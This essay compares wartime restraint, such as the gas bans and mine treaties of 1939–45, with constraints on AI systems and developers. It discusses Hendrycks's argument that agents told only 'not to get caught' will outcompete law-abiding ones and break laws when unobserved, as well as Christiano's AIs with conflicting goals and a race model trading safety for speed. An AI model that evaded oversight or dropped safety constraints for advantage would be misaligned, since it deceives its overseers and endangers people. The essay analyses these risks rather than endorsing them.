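# Does restraint survive competition? Wartime limits and constrained AI systems

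## The laws of war and the limits placed on AI

Between 1940 and 1945, Germany and Britain bombed each other's cities and killed many civilians. Both countries held stocks of poison gas, but neither used it on the other. Both also took many prisoners, most of whom came home. Kochavi reports in *Confronting Captivity* that Germany captured nearly 300,000 British and American troops and that almost all of them survived, although some three million Soviet prisoners died in German custody. The two countries dropped some limits and kept others, and it is not obvious why they kept the ones they did.

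People have long claimed that an army that accepts limits will lose to one that does not, so competition eliminates either the limits or those who keep them. They now say the same of AI systems, the companies that build them and the governments that want to use them. Testing the claim requires clearly defined terms and knowledge of what the limits in war are and who supports them.

### What a law of war is

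The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, governs how belligerents may fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives the standard outline in *What Is International Humanitarian Law?* Some of the rules protect people who are not fighting or have stopped, such as civilians, prisoners, the wounded and the shipwrecked. Others restrict weapons and tactics. A separate body of law, today the UN Charter, determines whether a state may go to war. The law of war applies to aggressor and defender alike, so a soldier whose government started an illegal war is still entitled to food and shelter if the other side captures him.

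These rules are already a compromise with military need. For example, an attack that kills civilians can be lawful if the attacker aimed at a military target and did not expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

States make the laws of war themselves, through treaties and custom, and there is no legislature that could outvote a reluctant power. Treaties bind only the states that have consented to them, as the ICRC's *Customary IHL* explains. Custom is a practice that states generally follow and accept as law, and in principle it binds everyone.

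The attempts to ban gas after the First World War illustrate this. In 1920 Britain asked a military commission of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, about gas. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), the officers replied that gas was cruel, but no crueller than certain other common methods if armies used it only against combatants. They thought a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. In 1922 the five main naval powers agreed on a treaty at Washington prohibiting gas, but the ban never took effect because France refused to ratify the treaty over its rules on submarines. States agreed on a general prohibition only in 1925, at a conference on the arms trade.

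### Why nobody reliably enforces it during a war

Police and courts enforce ordinary criminal law, but the law of war is enforced mostly by the warring parties themselves. Each state is supposed to train its soldiers in the rules and prosecute its own offenders. This works tolerably for a soldier who loots, but badly for an unlawful policy that the cabinet has approved.

International courts fill only part of the gap. The International Criminal Court in The Hague can try war crimes committed since July 2002 when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so. But it has no police force, according to the ICC's *The crimes*, and relies on governments to arrest suspects and hand them over. Its jurisdiction covers the nationals and territory of states that accept it, plus situations referred by the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a referral. A leader who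 stays in power and at home is therefore hard to arrest. Trials also come late. The Allies could try German leaders at Nuremberg in 1945 only because Germany had lost the war.

Inspection is often missing as well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, points out in *Geneva Protocol* that the 1925 ban on gas has no verification mechanism and that compliance is voluntary.

Two other pressures, reciprocity and third-party enforcement, can operate while the fighting goes on. Reciprocity means keeping a limit while the other side keeps it, and answering violations in kind. It is much older than any treaty. The conclusion to the *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, traces it through ancient Israel, the Hittite empire and the customary law of Somali clans, who promised to spare each other's women, children and shepherds. Modern law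 does not formally depend on reciprocity. A captor owes a prisoner decent treatment whatever the prisoner's government does, and the Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against captives. Third-party enforcement means that someone outside the contest penalizes a violator. A neutral state may cut off trade, or a court may act after the war; in commercial life, a customer may go elsewhere.

### The main treaties

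The wartime cases turn on a handful of instruments.

- The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 laid down general rules for fighting on land and at sea, and a declaration that accompanied the first of them banned shells for spreading asphyxiating gas, though not the release of gas from cylinders.
- The 1925 Geneva Protocol, in force since 1928, prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and of bacteriological weapons.
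- The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war obliged captors to treat captured soldiers humanely and to let representatives of a neutral state visit the camps.
- The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has accepted, protect the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners and civilians, and the third of them replaced the 1929 rules on prisoners.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons as well as their use, and requires states to destroy the ones they have.
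- The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel landmines, the kind that the victim sets off.

By Zanders's count, 146 states were party to the Geneva Protocol in April 2025. The Ottawa treaty had more than 160 parties in early 2026, but HillNotes' *The Future of the Ottawa Treaty* (2026), a briefing from Canada's parliamentary library, reports that major military powers have stayed outside it.

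They also differ in the kind of promise a state makes. The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders reads this as a contract, under which a state attacked with gas may use gas in return, and a party owes nothing to an enemy that never joined. In the 1920s, such enemies included colonised peoples and insurgents. When they ratified, many governments declared that they would cease to be bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the ban. China, India and the United States are among the countries that still hold such reservations. Since the Protocol also leaves states free to make and store gas, it amounts to what NTI calls a no-first-use agreement.

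Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, and an enemy's violation does not release it. A commitment is conditional if it lapses or weakens when competitors do not keep to it, and unconditional if it holds whatever competitors do. An unconditional commitment need not be permanent. The Ottawa treaty has no clause that releases a state because its enemy lays mines, but a party that is at peace can leave on six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) dates the last of these withdrawals to February 2026.

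### Restraint and what looks like it

Restraint means not using an option that one has and expects to be useful. For example, a patrol shows restraint if the soldiers believe they could learn the position of a minefield by torturing a prisoner, but don't torture him. A constraint is whatever produces restraint, whether a rule, a promise or a trained disposition.

Compliance is broader than restraint because it covers any behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the motive. An army that leaves its gas shells in the depot complies with the Geneva Protocol, but an observer who knows only this cannot tell whether the army held back. It may have been unable to use the shells, had no interest in using them, or been deterred.

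The simplest of these is inability. When war began in 1939, Germany did not yet have many of its newest chemical agents in a form it could fire or drop.

Lack of interest covers the weapon that an army has and sees no point in using. During the Iraqi revolt of 1920 British forces had tear-gas shells in the country and approval to fire them. Most historians think they never did so. The army had tested the shells and found them impractical. (London also worried about the political embarrassment, so even this is not a perfectly pure case.)

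A deterred belligerent has a weapon and would gain from using it if the enemy did not respond, but expects a response that would cancel the gain. The National Interest's *Chemical Weapons* says Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other because each feared that the other would retaliate with gas. This may not be the whole explanation, since different reasons could apply at different points in a war that lasted nearly six years. Germany later put nerve agents into weapons, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict*, so inability in 1939 cannot explain its restraint in 1944.

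Deterrence and reciprocity overlap, since a promise to respond in kind is also a threat. They differ when one side could gain from a violation that the enemy cannot punish. A belligerent restrained only by deterrence will commit the violation, while one that keeps the limit for as long as the enemy does will not.

These distinctions matter because each kind of non-use ends differently. Inability ends when the military obtains the weapon. Lack of interest ends when somebody improves the weapon or encounters a problem it would solve, and deterrence ends when the enemy can no longer retaliate. Restraint may outlast all of these changes, but it may also end without any material change if the people in charge give up the constraint. To tell these cases apart, historians need records of what weapons commanders had, what they thought the weapons would achieve, and what reasons they gave at the time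 for not using them.

Real cases are seldom as clear as the patrol and its prisoner. The United States never joined the Ottawa treaty, saying it still needed mines in Korea. But it produced no new ones for decades, and Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, records only one isolated use, in Afghanistan in 2002. Hardly using a weapon it called necessary looks like restraint, but some of this may have been lack of interest, since few recent US wars have involved holding a fixed front line.

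Some treaties try to remove a state's ability to use a weapon as well as forbidding its use. The parties to the Ottawa treaty have together destroyed over 53 million mines, by the treaty's own count (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2026). A state that has destroyed its stock must buy or build more mines before it can use them again, and other governments may notice. The Geneva Protocol creates no such delay because it doesn't require states to destroy their poison gas.

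### Where a limit on AI can sit

A constraint on AI can be part of a system's trained behaviour, the policy of the company that built it, or the rules a state sets for its army or industry.

Developers build a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts text well. They then train it further to behave in some ways and not in others. This training can make a model tend to refuse when a user asks how to make sarin. Such a constraint is a tendency spread through the parameters rather than a written rule that the program looks up, and it can be strong in some situations and weak in others.

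A company's policy binds people instead. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which dangers call for which precautions. For instance, it might commit the company to putting certain safeguards in place before it releases any model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. The company writes this promise itself, and like a treaty, the promise can be conditional or unconditional.

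States can restrict their own forces, for example by requiring an officer to approve every target that software proposes. They can also require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, and they can agree to binding limits with one another, as they did on gas and mines. Campaigners want a similar treaty for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2026 states met to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

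The levels are connected because a law can require a company to adopt a policy, and that policy can determine how the company trains its models. But the competition differs at each level. AI systems compete for users and tasks, companies for customers, investors and staff, and states for security. What they give up by accepting a limit also varies. A safety cost is the capability, money or time that an AI system or its developer loses because of a safety constraint. A refusal that also blocks a chemistry student's honest question has a safety cost, and so does a month of testing before a release.

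Restraint is hard to recognise in governments, companies and models alike. A government without autonomous weapons may have forbidden them or may lack the engineers to build them. A company that holds back a model may be keeping a promise, avoiding high running costs or trying to prevent a lawsuit. A model that gives no recipe for sarin may be refusing, or it may never have learned the chemistry. Historians cannot test a general's restraint by experiment, but researchers with access to a model's parameters can train a copy to stop refusing and then ask it again.

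## The argument that unrestrained competitors win

The claim that competition defeats restraint rests on several assumptions, which are easier to test one at a time. In full, the argument is:

1. A constraint that binds removes options that would help an actor compete.
2. A rival without the constraint gains more from those options than it pays for using them.
3. Competition is strong enough for this difference to decide who prevails.
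4. So competition eliminates restrained actors, or they give up their constraints.

The argument that unrestrained competitors win works only if three assumptions hold at once. For example, two haulage firms might bid for the same contracts while only one obeys the legal limit on drivers' hours. First, the limit must constrain the law-abiding firm, which it does only if that firm would otherwise run longer shifts. Second, the other firm must earn more from the extra deliveries than it loses through fines, crashes and drivers who quit. Third, freight must be limited, because the law-abiding firm may be safe if there is more than the two of them can carry.

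A single limit that survived a desperate war would refute the claim that restraint always loses. It would prove little about the weaker claim that restraint tends to lose. Testing that claim requires knowing how often limits fail and under what conditions.

### Selection and abandonment

The conclusion covers two outcomes. In selection, the restrained actor keeps its constraint and loses, shrinks or is replaced. In abandonment, it survives but drops the constraint.

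Suppose eight companies of equal size share a market, and four of them refuse to sell their customers' data. Ten years later, companies that refuse have a quarter of the market instead of half. Nobody could tell from the market shares alone whether the four kept their rule and lost half their business, or all eight stayed the same size and two of the four changed their policy.

To show that competition selects against restraint, a researcher has to track actors that kept their constraints over time and compare them with similar rivals that had none. Finding similar rivals is the main difficulty in testing whether violators win more often, since a large army that breaks the rules and wins may have won because of its size.

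To show that a government abandoned a limit under pressure from a competitor, a researcher needs evidence of motive. The government may instead have dropped the limit because voters changed their minds, or because a new minister never believed in it. Even abandonment under pressure doesn't prove that the forbidden option works, because leaders who wrongly think a weapon will save them may drop a limit as readily as leaders who are right.

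An actor that keeps a limit whatever its rivals do risks being eliminated by less restrained ones. If its commitment depends on their restraint, it can match them and survive, but only by abandoning the limit.

### Two strong versions of the claim

The best-known version of this argument is *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014). The blogger Scott Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for systems that everyone hates but everyone keeps going. In a passage reprinted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, he argues that once one competitor gains by giving up a shared value, the others must "sacrifice that value or be outcompeted and replaced". In his account, whether competitors abandon the value or are replaced by others without it, those who remain are about level again, but none of them has the value.

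Moontower Meta describes a public school system that moved the start of its year from late August to early August, which gave pupils more time to prepare for standardized tests. The writer expects other schools to follow until none has an advantage and families have lost their August holidays. Schools would all have abandoned the later start without any of them having to close.

Alexander also asks why things are not already much worse, and gives four reasons: excess resources, physical limitations, utility maximization and coordination. He considers only coordination a good reason. Actors with resources to spare can give up an advantage and still survive. Physical limits can make the ruthless option inefficient, as when an exhausted worker produces less. Utility maximization helps when competitors win by giving people what they want, since customers may want what a ruthless firm would sacrifice.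 Coordination lets competitors agree on a limit and penalize anyone who breaks it.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can win if people are, say, 95% selfish rather than entirely selfish. This probably depends on what the other 5% consists of. A single defector is enough to start the process Alexander describes, so a little kindness won't stop it unless some people also go to the trouble of punishing defectors.

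In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the argument to AI. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three because companies adapt them to different tasks, developers reuse old designs and data in new models, and users adopt some models more than others.

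To consider which agents will spread, Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. He expects the agent with the weaker constraint to do better in general, "because they have more options". It may seldom break the law, but it will gain whenever doing so is useful and nobody notices. Companies and governments will adopt the more effective agents to beat their rivals, and developers with less capable designs will copy better ones. He calls the resulting agents "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whatever their intentions.

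His mathematical support is the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in a population. In its standard form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is how much each individual grows or multiplies, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and is negative when individuals with more of the trait grow less. The second measures change within each line of descent, which includes abandonment. For the eight companies, z is 1 for a company that refuses to sell data and 0 for one that sells it. If the four that refuse shrink by half and the others grow by half, the first term is −0.25 and the second is zero. If no company grows or shrinks but two that refused start selling, the first term is zero and the second is −0.25. The equation is true of any population, so it doesn't determine which term will be larger or whether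 either will be negative.

The answer can also depend on whether one treats the product or the company as the individual. Hendrycks describes how Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its next browser, Edge, on the technology behind Google's Chrome. The old browser disappeared, but Microsoft survived by imitating its rival. Similarly, if a developer withdraws a cautious model and releases a looser one, selection has removed the cautious model, while the company has abandoned a constraint.

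The weakest step in Hendrycks's argument is the inference that more options lead to better results. An agent acting alone can ignore an extra option, but having one can hurt an agent that deals with other people, because they respond to what it might do. If a firm knows that a purchasing agent will lie whenever lying is safe, it might not give the agent access to a bank account. Hendrycks avoids this problem by supposing that the agent in his example breaks the law without getting caught, which assumes that the gain exceeds the loss.

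Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that seems likely to get very powerful AI before anyone else. Adversaries who feared for their survival might attack first. Convincing them that it would not use AI to destroy them would make such a war less likely, so the United States would serve its own interests by giving up that option. Patell and Guest cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States at times arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win a nuclear war.

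The promise is hard to make believable, because an aggressive government could say the same thing, wait until it had the advantage and then attack. A sincere government could also change its mind or leave office. Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be hard to achieve if adversaries were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, and easier if they had realistic doubts. So an actor can gain by giving up an option, but only if others can tell that it has done so.

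Hendrycks also cites the history of AI as evidence that competition is already eroding safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, in which programs learn from data or practice. Performance improved greatly, but developers lost much of their ability to see why a program does what it does. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because the builders of rule-based programs were already using the best methods they had.

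Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes limits on what AI agents can do and institutions that reward cooperation, and he accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives selection.

### Copying the winning strategy

Good values may be less of a handicap than Alexander and Hendrycks suppose. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers a contest between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The name comes from game theory, where the second player in some symmetrical games can't have a winning strategy because the first player could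 make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy too.

For example, an investor saving to donate mosquito nets can buy the same shares as one saving for a yacht, and his generosity costs him nothing until he spends the money.

Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument, and commenters on his post debated at length when the assumption fails. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that defers to its users would inherit their mistakes, which AIs with other goals could exploit. Christiano replied that he meant AI that follows its user's broad wishes, such as gaining influence while leaving the user in control, and does what the user would want on reflection. But he agreed that people might waste their position, for instance by handing resources to an AI with other goals because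 it seemed like a good idea at the time.

The assumption helps restrained actors less than it may seem to, because it is about actors with good ends, and restraint is a limit on means. An investor who has ruled out fraud can copy everything a crooked rival does except the fraud, so honesty costs little if fraud accounts for little of the rival's profit, and a lot if it accounts for most of it. Similarly, how much an army or an AI company loses through restraint depends on how much of its rival's success comes from the forbidden option, and on whether a permitted one would work nearly as well.

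Copying the winning strategy is also a poor answer when that strategy endangers everyone. A careful actor must then either lose or become careless too.

### A race that trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winning AI works with probability equal to its own team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

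Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. Teams with enmity 0 don't mind who wins, while teams with enmity 1 regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The weaker team can beat that by setting its safety level just below 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3. It would get only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 by letting the stronger team win, so it cuts its precautions and takes the lead.

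The stronger team therefore has to be less careful. If it lowers its safety to 0.4, the weaker team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and would get slightly less than 0.2. Letting the stronger team win is now worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the weaker team, so it has no reason to undercut. The stronger team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the stronger team's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same two teams, the chance of disaster is 80% at enmity 1 and zero at enmity 0.2.

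What the teams know also matters. For two teams and µ = 1, averaged over all the capabilities they might have, the chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. Each then has an even chance of winning, and cutting its safety level s by a small amount raises that chance by the same amount. At enmity e, each unit of extra chance is worth s × e, but the cut also adds risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s × e = ½, so s is 0.5 at enmity 1 and reaches 1 at enmity 0.5. A team that knows its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, and a leader that knows a rival is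 close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

Adding competitors usually increases the danger. At enmity 1, when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. The danger falls as skill becomes more important relative to cutting corners. If µ, which measures that relative importance, is 2 instead of 1, two such teams take full precautions even at enmity 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

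This is mostly a model of how teams abandon restraint. When teams know their own capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and competition changes only how careful that team is.

The same equations apply when a team refuses to adapt. If the stronger of the teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 insists on complete safety at enmity 1, its score is −0.2. The weaker team can then win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The careful team loses the race, as the selection argument predicts, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%. The careful team still does worse by its own values, because at enmity 1 it gains nothing from a rival's success, and it would have had a 20% chance of succeeding itself if it had cut its safety to 0.2.

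The model can't show that restraint loses in reality, because Armstrong and colleagues build the main premises into it. Every bit of safety lowers a team's score, and the highest score takes everything. They also leave out most of what might support a limit:

- **Repetition.** There is only one race, so no team has to worry about how its rivals will treat it next time. In repeated games, that worry can make it worthwhile to keep a limit.
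- **Retaliation.** A team that cuts its precautions may provoke its rivals to do the same, but they can't punish it in any other way.
- **Outside enforcement.** There are no regulators, courts or customers to penalize a careless team.

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would let teams move away from the equilibrium, but do not model them.

### How to test the premises

The evidence that would settle each part of the argument is different. The conclusion needs two rows because selection and abandonment can occur separately.

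| Part of the argument | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint removes useful options | People wanted the option and had a workable plan for using it | The option was useless, or a permitted one did nearly as well |
| Using those options pays | The user still gained after rivals had adapted | Retaliation, lost trust or outside penalties cancelled the gain |
| Competition is strong enough to make the difference decisive | Small advantages decided who won | Size, wealth or luck decided it, or the restrained side could afford the cost |
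| Selection follows | Restrained actors lost more often than similar unrestrained ones | They did as well or better |
| Abandonment follows | Records show that actors dropped limits because of a competitor | Actors kept limits under severe pressure, or dropped them for other reasons |

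## Chemical weapons and the cost of keeping a limit

The argument that unrestrained competitors win assumes that a constraint takes away something useful. If gas would have done little for Germany or Britain, neither gave up much by leaving its stocks unused. In that case their restraint, which people often cite as a limit that survived a total war, is a poor guide to limits that take away more.

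### Gas in the First World War

Armies turned to gas in 1915 because they were short of ordinary shells and could not get past each other's trenches. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* explains that they hoped gas would break the enemy's defence and let them advance again. Germany's first large attempt failed. On 31 January 1915, General Max Hoffmann watched from a church tower at Bolimów, west of Warsaw, as 18,000 shells of an early tear gas landed on the Russian lines. In an account quoted in the BBC's *How deadly was the poison gas of WW1?*, he said the cold had destroyed most of the gas's effect.

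Chlorine worked better. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres released it from their lines and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) gives the amount as 150 tonnes. The French troops facing the gas had no protection. Many died and many more fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. But the German command had regarded the attack as a trial and had few reserves ready to use the gap, and the infantry was wary of walking into its own gas. Allied soldiers were holding wet cloths over their mouths within days, and they had masks a few months later.

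After that, chemists competed with mask-makers. Phosgene was deadlier than chlorine and harder to notice. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, burned the skin and stayed on the ground for days, so a mask alone was not enough. Gas made up a growing share of ammunition, but it never ended the trench stalemate as the armies had hoped.

*Trauma-toxicology* estimates that about 125,000 tons of chemical agents were used in the war, killing 90,000 people and injuring 1.3 million. Around nine million soldiers died in the war, so gas caused roughly one death in a hundred. It caused a larger share of all killed and wounded, perhaps one in twenty, because only about 6% of gas casualties died. These figures are rough, and Jones estimates half a million gas victims in all, little more than a third of the *Trauma-toxicology* total.

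A small share of the deaths doesn't prove that gas was a poor weapon, since the armies fired far more explosive than gas. The higher totals work out at about eleven casualties per ton of agent. A soldier with blistered eyes is also out of the line for weeks, even if he recovers. Sheffield (2021), in *Gas Warfare in the First World War*, judges that gas lagged well behind artillery and disappointed those who thought it would win the war, but played a significant role in the Allied victory of 1918. In a lecture of the same title, the historian Edward Spiers (2017) goes further. He disputes the common view that gas failed, and treats it as a means of harassing the enemy and making other weapons more effective.

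In the German offensive of March 1918, German gunners contaminated British artillery positions with gas. TWZ's *A down and dirty guide to the truths and myths* explains that this helps an attacker because the gun crews must either stop to decontaminate or work in protective gear, which slows them down. So gas was useful to an army that already had a good plan and plenty of guns, but it couldn't replace either.

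### Why gas does little for an attacking army

The military historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Collections* (2020), an essay on his blog ACOUP, that modern armies gave up gas because it doesn't work well enough. His argument covers lethal agents on the battlefield, not tear gas or the use of gas to murder prisoners.

Devereaux's first reason is that protection is cheap. A modern American gas mask costs about $270 with filters, and a full protective suit somewhat less, while a rifle costs about $700. Only heavy armour or deep digging protects against explosives, and nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. For a few hundred dollars per soldier, a defender can therefore remove most of the value of the attacker's gas, but not of his shells. Gas still has some effect, because soldiers in masks see, hear and breathe badly, and tire sooner, so Devereaux overstates the point a little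 when he says it becomes almost useless.

Gas also spreads out. In 1995 members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The closed, crowded trains were nearly ideal conditions for an attacker, and the sarin killed 12 people and injured about a thousand. An army attacking in the open air needs tons of gas. Nerve agents are expensive to make, and many deteriorate in storage. Mustard gas keeps well, but the powers of the Second World War thought they would need tens of thousands of tons of it.

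Weather makes the results of a chemical attack hard to predict. Cold stops some agents from evaporating, rain washes them away, and the wind may turn. At Loos in September 1915, some of the chlorine that British troops released drifted back over their own trenches. An attacker who waits for the right wind cannot choose when to attack.

Finally, an attacking army has to cross the ground it has gassed. An agent that lingers obstructs the attackers too, while if it disperses quickly, the defenders need their masks only briefly. Defenders have less of a problem because they can contaminate ground they don't intend to cross.

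This last point became more important after 1918, when the best armies stopped relying on fixed lines. Devereaux calls their way of fighting the "modern system", a term from the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Small units use cover, move fast and let junior officers make decisions. Such an army tries to act faster than its enemy can respond, and using gas would slow it down. Armies that lack the equipment or training for this tend to fight from fixed positions. Gas is more useful to them because their other weapons are worse and their enemies may have no masks.

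### Why nobody used gas in Europe in 1939–45

In 1939 most governments expected gas attacks. Britain gave masks to its whole population, and nearly every major power built up a stockpile.

The Allies' policy was to use gas only in retaliation, as the historian Richard Overy describes in *Holding Their Breath*, his EuropeNow review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy. Roosevelt followed this policy even though the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. Yet in 1940 Churchill considered using gas first, against any German troops who landed in southern England. British and American planners also discussed using gas for the invasion of France in 1944. In 1943–44 the Royal Air Force listed German cities to attack with gas if Germany used it first, and increased its stock of gas bombs.

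In July 1944, as German flying bombs hit London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using poison gas would benefit Britain. He would use it only if it were a matter of life or death, or would shorten the war by a year. He thought it absurd to consider morality when everyone had used gas in the last war. The military planners advised against it because they did not expect a decisive result and thought Germany would respond with gas attacks on Britain. Churchill replied that he was not convinced, but that he could not take on the parsons and the warriors at the same time.

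Germany had nerve agents, which were deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had. A chemist at IG Farben discovered the first one, tabun, in 1936 while looking for insecticides, and German factories made thousands of tons of it during the war. Allied forces learned of it only when they captured German shells in 1945. By the usual account, Hitler asked about nerve agents in 1943, and Otto Ambros, a chemist and director at IG Farben, told him that the Allies probably had them too because the underlying chemistry was already in print, but the Allies had none.

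Four explanations compete for these facts: deterrence, low military utility, a taboo, and armies' dislike of the weapon.

**Deterrence.** Each side could hit the other's cities and said it would answer a gas attack. In 1942 Churchill publicly promised to treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on Britain. Hitler's mistake about nerve agents also fits, since a threat works if the enemy believes it. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari released mustard gas from a damaged Allied ship, and the Allies worked hard to hide the release. If Germany had learned of the cargo, it might have assumed the Allies were about to use gas and struck first.

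But the fear of retaliation didn't stop either side from bombing cities. Overy calls this a paradox, and Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald build much of their case on it in *Norms and Deterrence*, asking why leaders would fear gas more than incendiary bombs or submarine attacks on civilian ships. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a possible answer in the 1960s. Both sides can understand a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Bombing had no equally clear line between a factory and the streets around it, and it escalated step by step.

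Deterrence is a weaker explanation for why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and that the United States did not have to fear retaliation. They overstate the second point, because Japan had gas and could have used it on American troops, though not on American cities. In the summer of 1945, American officials discussed using gas to reduce losses in an invasion of Japan. The war ended before the invasion, so nobody knows whether the limit would have held.

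**Low military utility.** The British planners' advice in 1944 is direct evidence for Devereaux's view, because they considered gas and expected little from it. He also cites Stalin's restraint in 1941, when German armies were nearing Moscow. He doubts that either morality or fear of escalation held Stalin back, and concludes that Stalin saw no advantage in gas. This argument is weaker, because a desperate defender can still be deterred if he expects the enemy's reply to hurt him more than his own attack would help, and German aircraft could have gassed Soviet troops and cities.

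The argument can also become circular if we infer that gas was useless because nobody used it, then explain that nobody used it because it was useless. Price and Tannenwald note that military establishments often judged gas useful in some circumstances, and that the controversy over its value never ended. Low utility explains why gas was not worth a great risk in Europe better than it explains why nobody used gas in the caves of the Pacific.

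In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price argues that people came to see gas as a separate and illegitimate kind of weapon for historical reasons, some of them accidental. Governments had banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had used them in battle. Between the wars, predictions of gas attacks from the air made the weapon seem even more terrible. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* summarizes Price's view that afterward, the longer states had such weapons without using them, the more people believed that nobody should ever use them.

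This explains why leaders singled out gas while accepting fire-bombing. But few of them behaved as though gas was unthinkable. Churchill mocked the moral objection, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Overy concludes that Britain and the United States hesitated to use gas partly because of world opinion, but might have used it if they had thought it necessary. The German government murdered millions of people, many of them with gas, so it had no general aversion to poisoning human beings.

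Price and Tannenwald have a better version of the argument, which doesn't depend on leaders' feelings in 1944. They point out that all major studies give some weight to the armies' lack of preparation for gas warfare. They argue that armies were unprepared because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon, so the taboo affected what armies were ready to do even under leaders who cared nothing for it.

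Armies disliked gas because it required special units, training and supply and complicated every operation. Many officers also thought it was not a proper way for soldiers to fight. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who compared gas with submarine warfare and bombing, argues that military cultures like these were the main influence on whether limits held. His argument fits Britain in 1944 well, when military commanders resisted Churchill's interest in using gas. It fits the Pacific war less well, because some American officers wanted to use gas and Roosevelt's policy restrained them.

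All four probably contributed, at different times. In 1939 the armies were not ready for chemical warfare. In 1943 Hitler had nerve agents but believed the Allies had them too. By spring 1945 Germany had little left for retaliation to destroy, so fear of it should have been weak, but Germany had also lost most of its aircraft and fuel. Churchill is the only person clearly on record as keeping a limit against his own inclination, and his officers had told him that breaking it would gain him little.

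### Where armies did use gas

Since 1918 several governments have used chemical weapons. The main cases are:

| User and target | Agents | Could the target reply in kind? | The target's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Mustard gas, mostly from aircraft | No | Almost none |
| Japan against China, from 1937 | Irritants and mustard gas | Hardly | Little |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Mustard gas and nerve agents | Hardly | Poor |
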